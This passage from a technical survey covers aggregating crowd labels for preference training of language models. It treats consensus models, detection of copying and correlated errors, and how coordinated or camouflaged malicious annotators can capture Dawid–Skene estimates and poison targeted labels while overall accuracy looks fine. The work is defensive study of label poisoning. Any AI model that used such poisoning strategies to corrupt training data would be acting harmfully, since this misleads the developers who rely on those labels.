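To check the assumption that there is one shared truth, the analyst makes a table of how often each pair of informants agrees, corrects it for guessing and computes its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern of agreement one factor explains. If the assumption holds, the first eigenvalue should be several times larger than the second, and the rest should be small. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* gives the rule of thumb that a ratio below 3 to 1 indicates more than one set of correct answers.

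That rule would miss the minority in the opening example, where the ratio is about 4 to 1. The minority would have to make up about a quarter of the group to bring the ratio down to 3. If the groups disagreed on only a fifth of the comparisons, the rule would miss even a 50–50 split. A better test is whether the second eigenvalue is clearly larger than the third and later ones. Given enough items, the 20 minority members would pass this test, while 20 random spammers in their place would not.

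### Models with several truths

Mixture versions of the theory give each group its own answers. In the model of Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, every person belongs to one group and reports that group's consensus with some error and personal bias. The correlation between two people's answers is then a product of three terms:

corr(i, j) = corr(i, T_i) × corr(j, T_j) × corr(T_i, T_j)

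where T_i is the consensus of i's group. In the opening example, each person's correlation with their own group's view is 0.8, and the two groups' views have a correlation of zero. Two minority members therefore have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64, while a minority member and a majority member have one of 0. A random spammer has no correlation with anyone, including other random spammers. A single accuracy score hides this difference.

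The analyst has to choose the number of groups. Anders and colleagues recommend fitting the model with several numbers of groups, simulating new data from each fit, and keeping the smallest number that reproduces the eigenvalues of the real data. In a simulation with three groups of 20 people answering 30 items, the model put everyone in the right group. It has recovered groups of only six people from 30 items. But an extra group may not show up in the eigenvalues if it is much smaller than the largest group or has very similar beliefs.

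This version is for ratings on a continuous scale. *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (Anders and Batchelder, 2015) covers ordered ratings, and *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* (Anders, Alario and Batchelder) describes CCTpack, software for fitting such models. A version for two-choice answers, which most preference projects collect, dates from 2012.

A more recent model, from *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023), infers the number of groups along with its other parameters. It also uses a neural network's representation of each item, so answers about one item help predict a group's view of similar items. Gürkan and Suchow fitted the model to 40 datasets, mostly first impressions of faces but also ratings of jokes, risks, leaders and foods. No dataset was best described by a single consensus,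 and the average number of groups was 4.8.

Some of those groups may not be real viewpoints, because extra groups also give a model more ways to fit noise. A group is more believable if it improves predictions of answers the model has not seen. Allowing several groups improved predictive accuracy on 32 of the 40 datasets. On nutrition experts' ratings of foods, the model found two groups but predicted no better than with one.

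Community models also group annotators, but they assume that each item has one true label. They also assume that members of a community have similar confusion matrices, so they can use the other members' labels to help estimate the matrix of an annotator with few labels. This doesn't solve the opening problem, because minority members and random spammers have the same matrix and a community model would put them together. The models of Welinder and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, can separate them because they let an annotator's answers depend on the kind of item.

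### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, looked for minority views while training simulated robots from preferences. They coded each choice as +1 or −1 and made a table of the covariance between each pair of users' choices. The table's lead eigenvector, the pattern that explains the most of it, gives each user a weight. The combined label is the sign of the weighted vote.

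In one test, 15 simulated users judged a hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, a value near zero separated the two groups' weights. With 150 users split 110 to 40, a standard clustering method found two groups from the weights alone. Combining the votes within each group then reproduced that group's preferences with an error of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority.

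After 100,000 steps the split disappeared, because the robot had learned to move forward and jump at once and both groups preferred that behaviour. Whether an analyst can see a minority therefore depends on which comparisons people receive. A developer who wants to find one should include pairs that force a choice between the qualities people value.

Every user in the experiment followed one of the two goals, so it did not test the hardest case, in which some users answer purely at random. When two groups' views are uncorrelated, as in the opening example, the lead eigenvector gives both the minority and random spammers a weight of about zero, so telling them apart requires the second eigenvector. The method also requires every user to label every comparison, which is rare in preference data for language models.

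### Repeated answers and shared disagreements

Two kinds of evidence can distinguish a viewpoint from noise. An annotator with a settled view should give the same answer when asked again, and annotators who share a view should disagree with the majority on the same items. The table applies both tests to the opening example. The last row adds an honest annotator who has no settled view on the contested comparisons.

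| Annotator | Matches the majority on plain comparisons | Repeats their choice on contested ones, with sides swapped | Best agreement with any other group on contested ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority member | 90% | 82% | 82%, with the rest of the minority |
| Random spammer | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left | 50% | 0% | 100%, with others who pick the left |
| Honest but undecided | 90% | 50% | 50% |

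Repeating items can help identify an honest annotator even when nobody else shares their view. On 20 repeated contested comparisons, a minority member would choose the same response about 16 times and a random spammer about 10, and either count would typically vary by about 2 by chance. Looking for shared disagreements requires no repeats, but it does require several like-minded annotators who labeled overlapping items. The third row shows that a tight cluster can come from a coordinated plot as well as from a shared viewpoint. The next section considers such plots.

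Romney and colleagues cite field evidence that the two tests are related. When the anthropologist Boster asked Aguaruna informants to name manioc plants in a garden, those who agreed most with the other informants also agreed most with their own earlier answers. This supports using consensus as a sign of knowledge when informants draw on one shared body of knowledge. But when there are two camps, members of the smaller one can be just as consistent while agreeing with fewer people.

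Most datasets contain no repeated items, so Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025), in *ARTICLE*, measure an annotator's consistency by how predictable their labels are. They show a language model ten of the annotator's labels as examples and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they class the annotator as inconsistent. They tested this on two collections of comments rated for offensiveness.

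The method's results differ greatly from those of filters based on agreement. The list of annotators it classed as inconsistent and the list CrowdTruth rated poorly had an overlap of 0.35–0.40 on one dataset and 0.16–0.20 on the other, where overlap is the number of annotators on both lists divided by the number on either. Two unrelated lists that each contained half of the annotators would have an overlap of 0.33. The method's lists from different language models overlapped by 0.60–0.68, so it is at least fairly stable.

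It is less clear that the method finds bad annotators. It removed about 30% of the annotators from one dataset and 45% from the other, far more than the 2–4% that worked best on DICES-350. Dutta and colleagues report that a language model could predict the remaining annotators' labels more easily than those of the annotators CrowdTruth kept, but they had chosen their annotators for that predictability. Someone who calls everything offensive is also easy to predict, and a language model may do badly on an annotator whose culture it represents poorly. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't reliably separate justified disagreement from inconsistency.

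### When there is a right answer, or no settled preference

Annotators who dissent are sometimes wrong. Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge and estimated each student's competence without using the answer key. The estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the model inferred the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. On tasks like this, a model that assumes one correct answer per question is the better choice, because a model that allows several would treat a shared misconception as correct for the people who hold it.

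The model got the exception wrong because most of the students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. Neither kind of model can determine which side of a factual dispute is right. That takes reference labels or someone who looks up the answer. Many preference comparisons mix facts with taste. One response may be more accurate but less pleasant to read, so it helps to ask about accuracy and preference separately.

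Other dissent reflects no stable opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether answers are real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research showing that people often answer questions they have no view on, or make up a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

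Researchers looked for annotators in PRISM who had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no basis for a preference. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the annotator could reasonably have judged the response in more than one way. The researchers assigned these categories themselves, so the proportions are only rough, but the changes in score are hard to dismiss.

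Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. A multiple-truth model can't make such answers usable, because they don't express a stable minority view.

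Dropping inconsistent annotators changes the result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments.

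Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so a consistency filter may favour people who use the top of the scale. If so, it removes a more permissive viewpoint along with the noise, much as the agreement filters removed dissenters. Annotators' demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter is less likely to exclude a particular social group. But Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

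Annotators can also be perfectly consistent while answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. If enough people held each interpretation, they would look like two cultures. Interviews with a few annotators from each group could reveal the misunderstanding, and clearer instructions would then be a better remedy than removing people or training a separate model for each group.

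## When annotators' errors are not independent

The formula that recovers accuracies from agreement rates fails badly when annotators copy. Suppose annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. Annotators 2 and 3 are right only 60% of the time and always give the same answer. Annotator 1 then agrees with each of them on 58% of items, and they agree with each other on all of them:

- c_12 = c_13 = 0.16 and c_23 = 1
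- s_1² = 0.16 × 0.16/1 = 0.0256, so s_1 = 0.16 and p_1 = 0.58
- s_2² = 0.16 × 1/0.16 = 1, so p_2 = 1.0, and p_3 is the same

The formula estimates that the good annotator is little better than a guesser and that the two who copy are perfect. The inferred labels match the copied labels, so they are right 60% of the time instead of 90%.

The formula explains agreement only by how well both annotators track the truth. Two independent annotators with an accuracy of 0.6 would agree on 52% of items. To fit 100% agreement, the model has to treat both as always right, which makes every disagreement annotator 1's mistake. The copied answer has been counted as independent evidence. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023) points out that votes may agree because the voters are all accurate, because they are all inaccurate, or because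 they rely on similar decision processes. Assuming conditional independence rules out the last explanation. The output doesn't reveal the problem, because three accuracies can fit these three agreement rates exactly.

Occasional copying is enough to do damage. In the next table, annotator 3 copies annotator 2 on some items and answers the rest independently.

| Share of items copied | Estimate for annotator 1 (truly 0.90) | Estimate for annotators 2 and 3 (truly 0.60) |
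|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

Once annotator 3 copies the other weak annotator's label on one item in eight, all three annotators appear equally reliable. Two weak annotators who label independently agree only slightly more often than chance, so even a little copying accounts for most of their agreement above chance.

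### How a minority captures the estimate

A larger pool of annotators gives some protection, but less than one might expect. Suppose 80 honest annotators, whose errors are independent, and a coordinated group all label the same large set of two-choice items. The group's members follow a shared plan unrelated to the truth, so they all give the same answer to each item and are right half the time.

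Two solutions compete. In the correct one, the latent truth is the real truth and the group's members look like guessers. In the captured one, the latent truth is the group's answer, its members look perfect, and the honest annotators look like guessers. With H honest annotators of accuracy p, the captured solution has the higher likelihood once the group has more than about

H·(1 − h(p)) members, where h(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p)

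Here h(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about one honest label when the true answer is known. At an accuracy of 0.7 it is 0.88 bits out of a possible 1, so the true answer predicts an honest annotator's label only weakly. The group's answer predicts its members' labels exactly, and the likelihood is higher for solutions that predict the labels better.

| Accuracy of the 80 honest annotators | Group size at which the captured solution has the higher likelihood | Group size that wins about half of the votes in which it opposes the truth |
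|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.8 | 23 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 43 | 64 |

When honest annotators are weak, ten saboteurs among 90 annotators are enough to make the captured solution the most likely fit. EM started from the majority vote will probably still reach the correct solution, because ten votes seldom overturn an average honest margin of 32. But the usual precaution of running EM from several starts and keeping the most likely fit would select the captured solution. If sabotage is a concern, two good fits that rate different people as reliable are a reason to investigate, and the choice between them shouldn't rest on likelihood.

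These sizes assume that everyone labels every item. When each item has only a few labels, the group's influence depends on how often its members label the same item. Suppose 100 annotators each label 200 comparisons, with four labels per comparison. If software assigns the comparisons at random, two of three colluders label the same comparison about 18 times, and all three almost never do. If annotators can choose their own work, the three can pick the same 200 comparisons, which are 4% of the dataset, and supply three of the four labels on each. They then win every vote on those comparisons, and EM estimates that they are perfectly accurate. The honest annotators who supplied the fourth labels lose about one vote each, which hardly changes their estimates.

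### Innocent reasons for shared mistakes

Most shared errors probably arise without collusion. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of annotators who had similar training and so respond alike to the same tasks. Herde and colleagues describe eight people labelling a photograph of a jaguar, most of whom call it a leopard. Those who get it wrong have not copied each other, but they all lack the same specialist knowledge, and they outnumber the people who have it.

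In preference data, a shared bias towards long answers would have a similar effect. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time when the better response is the longer one, but only 60% when it is the shorter one, and the two cases are equally common. Their true accuracy is 0.75, but the agreement formula estimates it at 0.79 because they tend to make their mistakes on the same comparisons. An annotator with no length bias, who is right 75% of the time in both cases, gets an estimate of 0.71 when compared with two biased annotators, and so is rated below them despite being equally accurate.

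When the analyst suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for longer responses, a simple remedy is to record each label as "longer" or "shorter" instead of A or B. The confusion matrix then has one row for comparisons where the longer response is better and another for the rest, so it can represent the bias directly, and the remaining errors are independent again.

Annotators who paste comparisons into the same chatbot are harder to deal with. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and each person working alone would be right 70% of the time. Using the chatbot makes each annotator more accurate, but the developer, who paid for many human judgments, gets only the chatbot's. If the model's inferred labels match the chatbot's answers, they are also right 80% of the time, while a majority vote of 80 people working independently would almost never be wrong.

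Annotators may all make the same error because they follow the same misleading instruction. If the guidelines tell them to prefer responses with citations, and everyone obeys, responses with invented citations win by large margins. The estimated latent truth then matches whatever the guidelines reward, so every annotator looks reliable, and no check that uses only the labels can find the fault.

It is unclear how common these causes are in current preference data. In *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers*, Jiang, Niu and colleagues (2019) call copying between workers common in practice, especially when tasks are questionnaires, but they wrote before annotators could copy from chatbots. A developer can use reference labels to measure how often its own annotators make errors on the same items. If two annotators are each wrong on 20% of 400 reference items,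 independent errors would overlap on about 16 items, give or take 4. Forty shared errors would show that the errors are not independent, although some of the excess could come from items that are hard for everyone.

### Comparing each pair's agreement with the model's prediction

Without reference labels, the best check is to compare how often each pair of annotators agrees with how often the fitted model says they should. For two-choice items with symmetric errors, the prediction is the familiar product, c_ij = s_i·s_j. With full confusion matrices, the predicted agreement rate is

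Σ_k π_k Σ_l θ_i(k, l)·θ_j(k, l)

A pair that agrees much more than this has something in common that the model lacks.

The check needs more than three annotators, so we add two independent ones to the copying example, annotator 4 with an accuracy of 0.8 and annotator 5 with 0.7. Three of the five are now independent and more accurate than the copiers. EM started from the majority vote still settles on the labels given by annotators 2 and 3, because their two votes win unless all three others oppose them. It estimates the copiers' accuracy at 1.0 and the others' at 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. The table compares the predictions of that solution with those of the correct one.

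| Pair | Observed agreement | Predicted by the correct solution | Predicted by the captured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 (copiers) | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In the correct solution, the copiers agree with each other more than the model predicts, but in the captured solution they look normal and the three honest annotators show the excess agreement instead. Excess agreement therefore shows that the pool contains a cluster the model has not explained, but an analyst who flags the pairs with the largest excess may flag honest annotators.

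Estimating one person's accuracy from several different trios helps to separate the two cases. In this example, five of annotator 1's six trios give an accuracy of 0.9, and the one with both copiers gives 0.58. For annotator 2, the three trios that include annotator 3 give 1.0 and the other three give 0.6. Such a spread is a warning that errors may not be independent, and the most common value is right for annotator 1. The triangular estimator of Bonald and Combes would do badly here, because it relies on the pair whose agreement is furthest from chance, which is the two copiers.

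On real preference data, the main obstacle is noise. MultiPref has 227 annotators, who form 25,651 pairs, but each comparison has only four labels, so a pair shares about 2.4 comparisons on average. That is too few for a useful agreement rate. Even with plenty of overlap, about 35 pairs would exceed their predicted agreement by three standard errors through chance alone, so a cut-off of four or more standard errors is safer. Pooling the pairs within a group helps a great deal, because a group of ten annotators contains 45 pairs, which would share about 110 comparisons in total. However, the analyst must first have some idea of who belongs to the group.

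Comparing pairs of annotators also misses an error that everyone shares equally, because the model accounts for the extra agreement by raising everyone's estimated accuracy. The way the votes split can still reveal the error. Suppose four annotators with the length bias described above label each comparison. The fitted accuracy of 0.79 predicts that 16% of comparisons will split two against two. The real figure is 20%, because the mistakes are concentrated in comparisons where the shorter response is better. This check works only if the annotators sometimes disagree, so it can't detect a misleading instruction that all of them always follow.

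### Models that allow linked errors

Several models drop the independence assumption. They differ mainly in how much they add to the Dawid–Skene model, and so in how much data they need. The table uses MultiPref's 227 annotators and two possible labels, with three subtypes per category and five groups chosen for illustration.

| Approach | What it adds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Dawid–Skene | Nothing | 455 |
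| Hidden groups | A group for each annotator and a confusion matrix for each group | 465, plus 227 group memberships |
| Subtypes | A separate confusion row for each subtype of each true category | 1,367 |
| Pair weights | One weight for every pair of annotators | 26,106 |
| Copy detection | A probability of copying for every pair, in each direction | 51,302, plus the accuracies |

**Pair weights.** The most direct approach comes from Ghahramani and Kim (2003), in *Bayesian Classifier Combination*, who start from the case of one good classifier and several poor ones with highly correlated mistakes. The later conference version, *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (2012), notes that the sources can also be human assessors. In their dependent model, the probability of a set of labels, given a true category t, is

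(1/Z)·exp(Σ_k V_k(t, y_k) + Σ_{j<k} W_jk·[y_j = y_k])

The V terms serve the same purpose as the confusion matrices. The bracket equals 1 when annotators j and k give the same label and 0 otherwise, so a positive W_jk makes matching labels more probable, whatever the true label is. Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In the copying example, a very large W_23 makes the votes of annotators 2 and 3 count as one. Their shared answer then has a log-odds weight of 0.41 instead of 0.81, far below annotator 1's 2.20.

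The model is hard to fit. It has as many pair weights as there are agreement rates, and it has accuracies to estimate as well, so the agreement rates alone cannot determine all the parameters. The analyst has to add rarer patterns among several annotators, a prior that keeps most weights near zero, or some known labels. Computing Z exactly also requires summing over every possible combination of labels, and there are 2²²⁷ combinations for 227 annotators with two options.

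Ghahramani and Kim tested the model on three to five computer classifiers, with some true labels available during fitting. Compared with their independent model, it reduced the error rate on a set of digits from 2.6% to 2.4% in one experiment and from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. It did worse in the other four comparisons, most clearly on DNA data, where the error rate rose from 7.6% to 9.0%. They suggest that this dataset was too small and its categories too uneven. Fitting without any known labels seemed to work less well in early trials, which is discouraging because most annotation projects have none.

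**Hidden groups.** Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, detect strongly dependent classifiers without reference labels and re-estimate their accuracies. Ibrahim and colleagues explain the model behind this. Each group has a hidden answer to every item. The groups' answers are independent once the true label is fixed, and the members' labels are independent once their group's answer is fixed. This makes two layers of Dawid–Skene models, and the fitting has three steps:

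1. Compute how strongly each pair of annotators' labels correlate, and cluster the annotators so that strongly linked ones fall into the same group.
2. Fit a Dawid–Skene model inside each group to infer its hidden answers.
3. Treat each group as a single annotator, and combine the groups' answers to infer the true labels.

In the five-annotator example, annotators 2 and 3 would form a group and the other three would remain separate. The group then has one vote and an accuracy of 0.6, and the other three get their correct accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

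This adds few parameters, but the clustering needs good overlap between annotators because it uses the same noisy pairwise rates as the check above. The last step also needs at least three groups, for the same reason that the original model needs three annotators. The first version handled only two-choice labels, and Traganitis and Giannakis extended it to more choices. Ibrahim and colleagues report a synthetic test with 80 annotators in four groups and three label categories. Fitting the groups first improved the labels inferred by both EM and simple majority vote, but the test favours this method because the data contain four clearly separated groups.

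*Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) proposes a model called enhanced Bayesian classifier combination. (Ghahramani and Kim used the same name for an unrelated model that marks each item as easy or hard.) According to *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020), the 2019 model divides each true category into several subtypes. In this model, annotators err independently within a subtype, but their error rates change together from one subtype to the next. For the length bias, one subtype of "A is better" could contain the comparisons where A is longer and another those where A is shorter, without anyone having to identify length as the cause.

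In Li and colleagues' model, the number of parameters grows with the number of annotators instead of the number of pairs. They say that earlier models of correlation scaled poorly to large groups and could not handle missing labels efficiently, and that theirs avoids both problems. On 17 real datasets, it had a higher average accuracy than ten other methods. This is the best evidence for any of these models, because the data came from real crowds. It shows that allowing for shared errors improves labels, but not that the model can identify a coordinated group.

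It may not be able to do so safely. With two subtypes per category, the model can describe one coordinated group exactly, using four kinds of item, one for each combination of the true label (A or B) and the group's answer (A or B). But these four kinds can be sorted into two categories by either the true label or the group's answer, and both arrangements have the same likelihood. Only the prior can then separate them, and a prior that favors accurate annotators will tend to favor the arrangement that makes more of them look accurate.

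**Similarity between annotators.** Herde and colleagues train a neural network that places each annotator at a point in an abstract space, with similar annotators close together. During training, annotators in dense clusters count for less than those in sparse regions. Herde and colleagues report that this makes the classifier robust against many correlated spammers. However, accurate annotators may also resemble one another, so penalizing clusters could reduce their influence too.

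*A Correlated Worker Model for Grouped, Imbalanced and Multitask Data* (Nguyen, 2016) uses groups known in advance and models correlations between the entries of confusion matrices. Its model consistently beat competing methods on two citizen-science datasets, one of medical citations and one of galaxies. The correlations help to estimate the error rates of an annotator who has given few labels. But annotators with similar error rates don't necessarily make mistakes on the same items, so detecting copies requires comparing their individual answers.

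### Detecting copies

Jiang and colleagues illustrate copying with five workers who each report where five researchers work. Only worker 1 gets all five right. Workers 4 and 5 copy from worker 3, with occasional mistakes, and a majority vote then gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers.

Their method looks for shared wrong answers. Two careful people often give the same right answer, but they seldom hit on the same wrong one. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracies of two workers, n the number of possible wrong answers, and r the probability that a copier copies a given answer. The method compares these probabilities:

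| What the two workers did | Probability if independent | Probability if worker 1 copies worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | S = A₁A₂ | r·A₂ + (1−r)·S |
| Same wrong answer | F = (1−A₁)(1−A₂)/n | r·(1−A₂) + (1−r)·F |
| Different answers | D = 1 − S − F | (1−r)·D |

The probability of copying is found by multiplying the ratio of the last two columns across all shared items and combining the product with a prior. If both accuracies are 0.8 and r is 0.5, a shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.1, and a disagreement halves them. A shared wrong answer multiplies them by 26 when there are ten possible wrong answers, 8 when there are three, and 3 when there is one.

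Copying is therefore much harder to detect in two-response comparisons than in open questions. For a copier like this one, 100 shared comparisons would typically raise the odds of copying by a factor of about 39,000, which is enough even when thousands of pairs are being tested. Six shared comparisons would only double the odds. Requiring a short written reason with each preference would make copying easier to detect, because a reason can be worded in many ways and a copied phrase stands out.

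The algorithm estimates how likely each answer is to be independent and discounts it accordingly. It doesn't discard suspected copiers, since they may also do some work of their own. Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulations with copiers, its results were clearly more precise than those of existing methods.

The method depends on identifying which shared answers are wrong, but without an answer key it starts by treating the majority vote as the truth. If the copiers win the vote, their shared mistakes are counted as correct, and honest annotators who agree on the right answer appear to be making the same mistake. Repeating the calculation can correct this only if enough of the initial answers were right.

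The other weakness is that the basic version assumes all wrong answers are equally likely. Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, collected 2,680 labels from 67 people and found that people tend to make particular errors on particular categories. On a set of 19 dog categories, average accuracy was 43%. Two annotators with that accuracy would give the same wrong answer on about 2% of images if they spread their mistakes evenly over the other 18 categories. If all the mistakes on each category were split evenly between two lookalikes, the figure would be 16%, and honest annotators would look like copiers. Jiang and colleagues also give an extension that allows some wrong answers to be more likely than others, which is the better choice when the annotators are people.

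### A plot, a shared tool or a viewpoint

Labels can show that annotators form a cluster, but not why. The hidden-group model, in which a group shares an error, predicts the same pattern of correlations as the previous section's models with several truths, in which the group sincerely agrees. Both interpretations therefore fit the data equally well.

Even if a model assumes that each item has one true label, two clusters of annotators are not enough to tell which cluster is right, just as two annotators are not enough to tell which annotator is right. A third independent group, if there is one, would make it possible to tell.

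Asking annotators to repeat comparisons can sometimes help distinguish copying from a shared viewpoint or misconception. Two people who share a viewpoint or misconception still make their own careless slips. If each gives the same answer on 82% of repeated comparisons, and they work separately, they should agree with each other on no more than about 82%. Agreement on 98% would mean that even their slips coincide, which points to copying or a common source. This holds regardless of how hard the items are or what the annotators believe. But the test detects copying only when annotators agree with each other more often than they repeat their own answers. It misses people who follow the same answer sheet both times, or a chatbot that always gives the same reply, because their answers never change.

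Such a result still couldn't distinguish collusion from two annotators independently using the same chatbot. A group can also coordinate without exchanging answers, by following a simple rule such as favouring responses that mention a certain product. Its members' labels will then look like those of people who happen to like the product.

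## Annotators who earn a high score and misuse it

A reliability estimate is an average over items, so it shows how often an annotator is wrong but not where. Suppose two annotators each label 200 comparisons and get 10 wrong. One made ten unrelated slips. The other, a camouflaged annotator, deliberately chose the wrong response in all ten comparisons on one topic. Both have an accuracy of 0.95. If the topic is no harder than the rest for everyone else, the Dawid–Skene likelihood is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how often each combination of labels occurs. Collecting more labels makes both estimates more precise but doesn't help distinguish the two annotators.

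A high estimate also gives an annotator more influence. An annotator with an estimated accuracy of 0.95 gets a log-odds weight of 2.94, which is more than the combined weight of 2.54 for three honest annotators with an accuracy of 0.70 each. If all four label every item, the model's label always matches the camouflaged annotator's. The model then gets 95% of all labels right, compared with 86% for an equal vote, but it gets every targeted item wrong.

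The damage shrinks as each item gets more labels from honest annotators. The table shows the share of targeted items labelled correctly when one camouflaged annotator opposes honest annotators who are each right 70% of the time.

| Honest annotators per item | Log-odds weights | Equal votes, ties split at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 56% |
| 8 | 55% | 81% |
| 20 | 89% | 95% |

Preference models have the same weakness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that the usual reliability parameter is a single number, fixed across all contexts. In RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues described earlier, this number determines how far a label can move the language model. If the model gives an annotator's choice a probability of 0.1, training moves that probability towards 0.68 when the annotator's reliability is 0.95, but only towards 0.21 when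 it is 0.70.

### A good record followed by bad labels

An average also responds slowly to changes in behaviour. If an annotator is right on 950 of 1,000 items and then gets the next 50 all wrong, their accuracy falls only to 0.90. Their weight is still 2.25, enough to outvote two honest annotators who each have an accuracy of 0.70. Their agreement with other annotators on the latest 50 labels alone would show the change clearly.

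Scores earned elsewhere are even less informative. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) used Mechanical Turk workers to label Reddit submissions, and required an approval rating of at least 98% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Agreement in the first two batches was only 0.75 and 0.71, below the expected 0.80. The paper found that several prolific annotators were labelling without reading, and it blames employers who approve bad work for fear of bad reviews.

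The researchers removed the labels of anyone who matched the majority of the other annotators on less than 25% of items. They later accepted only people who had given at least 20 labels and matched the majority on at least half. This is a better test than an approval rating because it measures work on the task itself. But it would not catch someone who read carefully for 20 labels and then became careless, unless the researchers kept measuring agreement. These annotators seem to have been saving effort, so the case is evidence that people exploit a good score for money, but not that they use one for sabotage.

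### Measured damage to the Dawid–Skene model

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, measured how much damage camouflaged annotators can do to the Dawid–Skene model. They took three real two-choice datasets and added simulated malicious annotators, who each gave as many labels as the average honest annotator. They assumed the attacker knew the aggregation method and every label from the honest annotators. The table shows how many inferred labels changed when 27% of annotators were malicious.

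| Task | Items | Honest annotators | Honest labels per item | Inferred labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine or social smile | 2,134 | 64 | 8 | Nearly 50% |
| Same product or not | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | At most about 30% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | At most about 2% |

The sentiment data held up best because 20 honest labels usually produce a large margin for the right answer. The number of labels per item doesn't explain why the smile data did worse than the product data, though. One likely reason is that smiles are hard to judge. Majority vote got only 72% of them right in the earlier test of GLAD. Another is that a larger share of the smiles would get malicious labels. With random assignment, only about 4% of the smiles would get none, compared with about a third of the product items.

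In the smile data, two camouflaged annotators who gave 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the inferred labels, although they supplied less than 3% of all the labels. The model gave them reliability estimates as high as those of honest people. Annotators who inverted every answer or answered at random had little effect, because the model gave the inverters very low estimates and the guessers estimates near 0.5.

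Apart from the problem with averaging, those high estimates were partly wrong because malicious labels that change an item's inferred answer then count as correct, as with the coordinated groups described earlier. When a later study, described below, used reference labels to score annotators who followed the same strategy, they scored much lower than honest ones.

The share of labels changed also overstates the harm. Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that some of the changed labels may have been wrong before and right afterwards. If 75% of the smile labels were right at first and half of them changed regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would fall to 50%, a loss of 25 percentage points instead of 50.

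### How other aggregation methods compare

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods on the same product and sentiment data and on simulated data. When malicious annotators gave wrong answers to everything, Dawid–Skene was among the two most robust methods. Its accuracy dropped little while such annotators were few, but collapsed once they made up 40–50% of the group.

The ranking changed when malicious annotators gave wrong answers only on a chosen 10–20% of items and answered the rest correctly. Dawid–Skene and a related Bayesian method then lost the most accuracy on the targeted items. Overall accuracy rose as more malicious annotators joined, because they labeled the other items correctly. A developer who monitored only overall accuracy would think the dataset was improving.

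Two methods resisted targeted errors best. One was a variant of majority vote that penalises annotators on disputed items. The other was LAA-S, a neural network that infers labels. LAA-S was also one of the two best methods in the other tests, so it may be a good choice for producing labels. But it doesn't explicitly estimate each annotator's reliability, so the developer can't use it directly to flag anyone.

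In another test, malicious annotators randomly mixed honest answers with wrong ones. Dawid–Skene still estimated their average accuracy well. As the share of honest answers grew, the labels first became less accurate, then improved as the honest answers outweighed the wrong ones. Malicious annotators can therefore make the labels less accurate even when their reliability is estimated accurately.

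Recent work still often tests aggregation only against annotators who are easier to spot. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) randomised the labels of up to half the annotators in the Dopanim image dataset. All the models coped with a few such annotators. Dawid–Skene generally did better than the item-response models when there were few, and worse when there were many. We can learn little about camouflage from this experiment, because none of the simulated annotators had earned a high score.

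### An attacker who knows less

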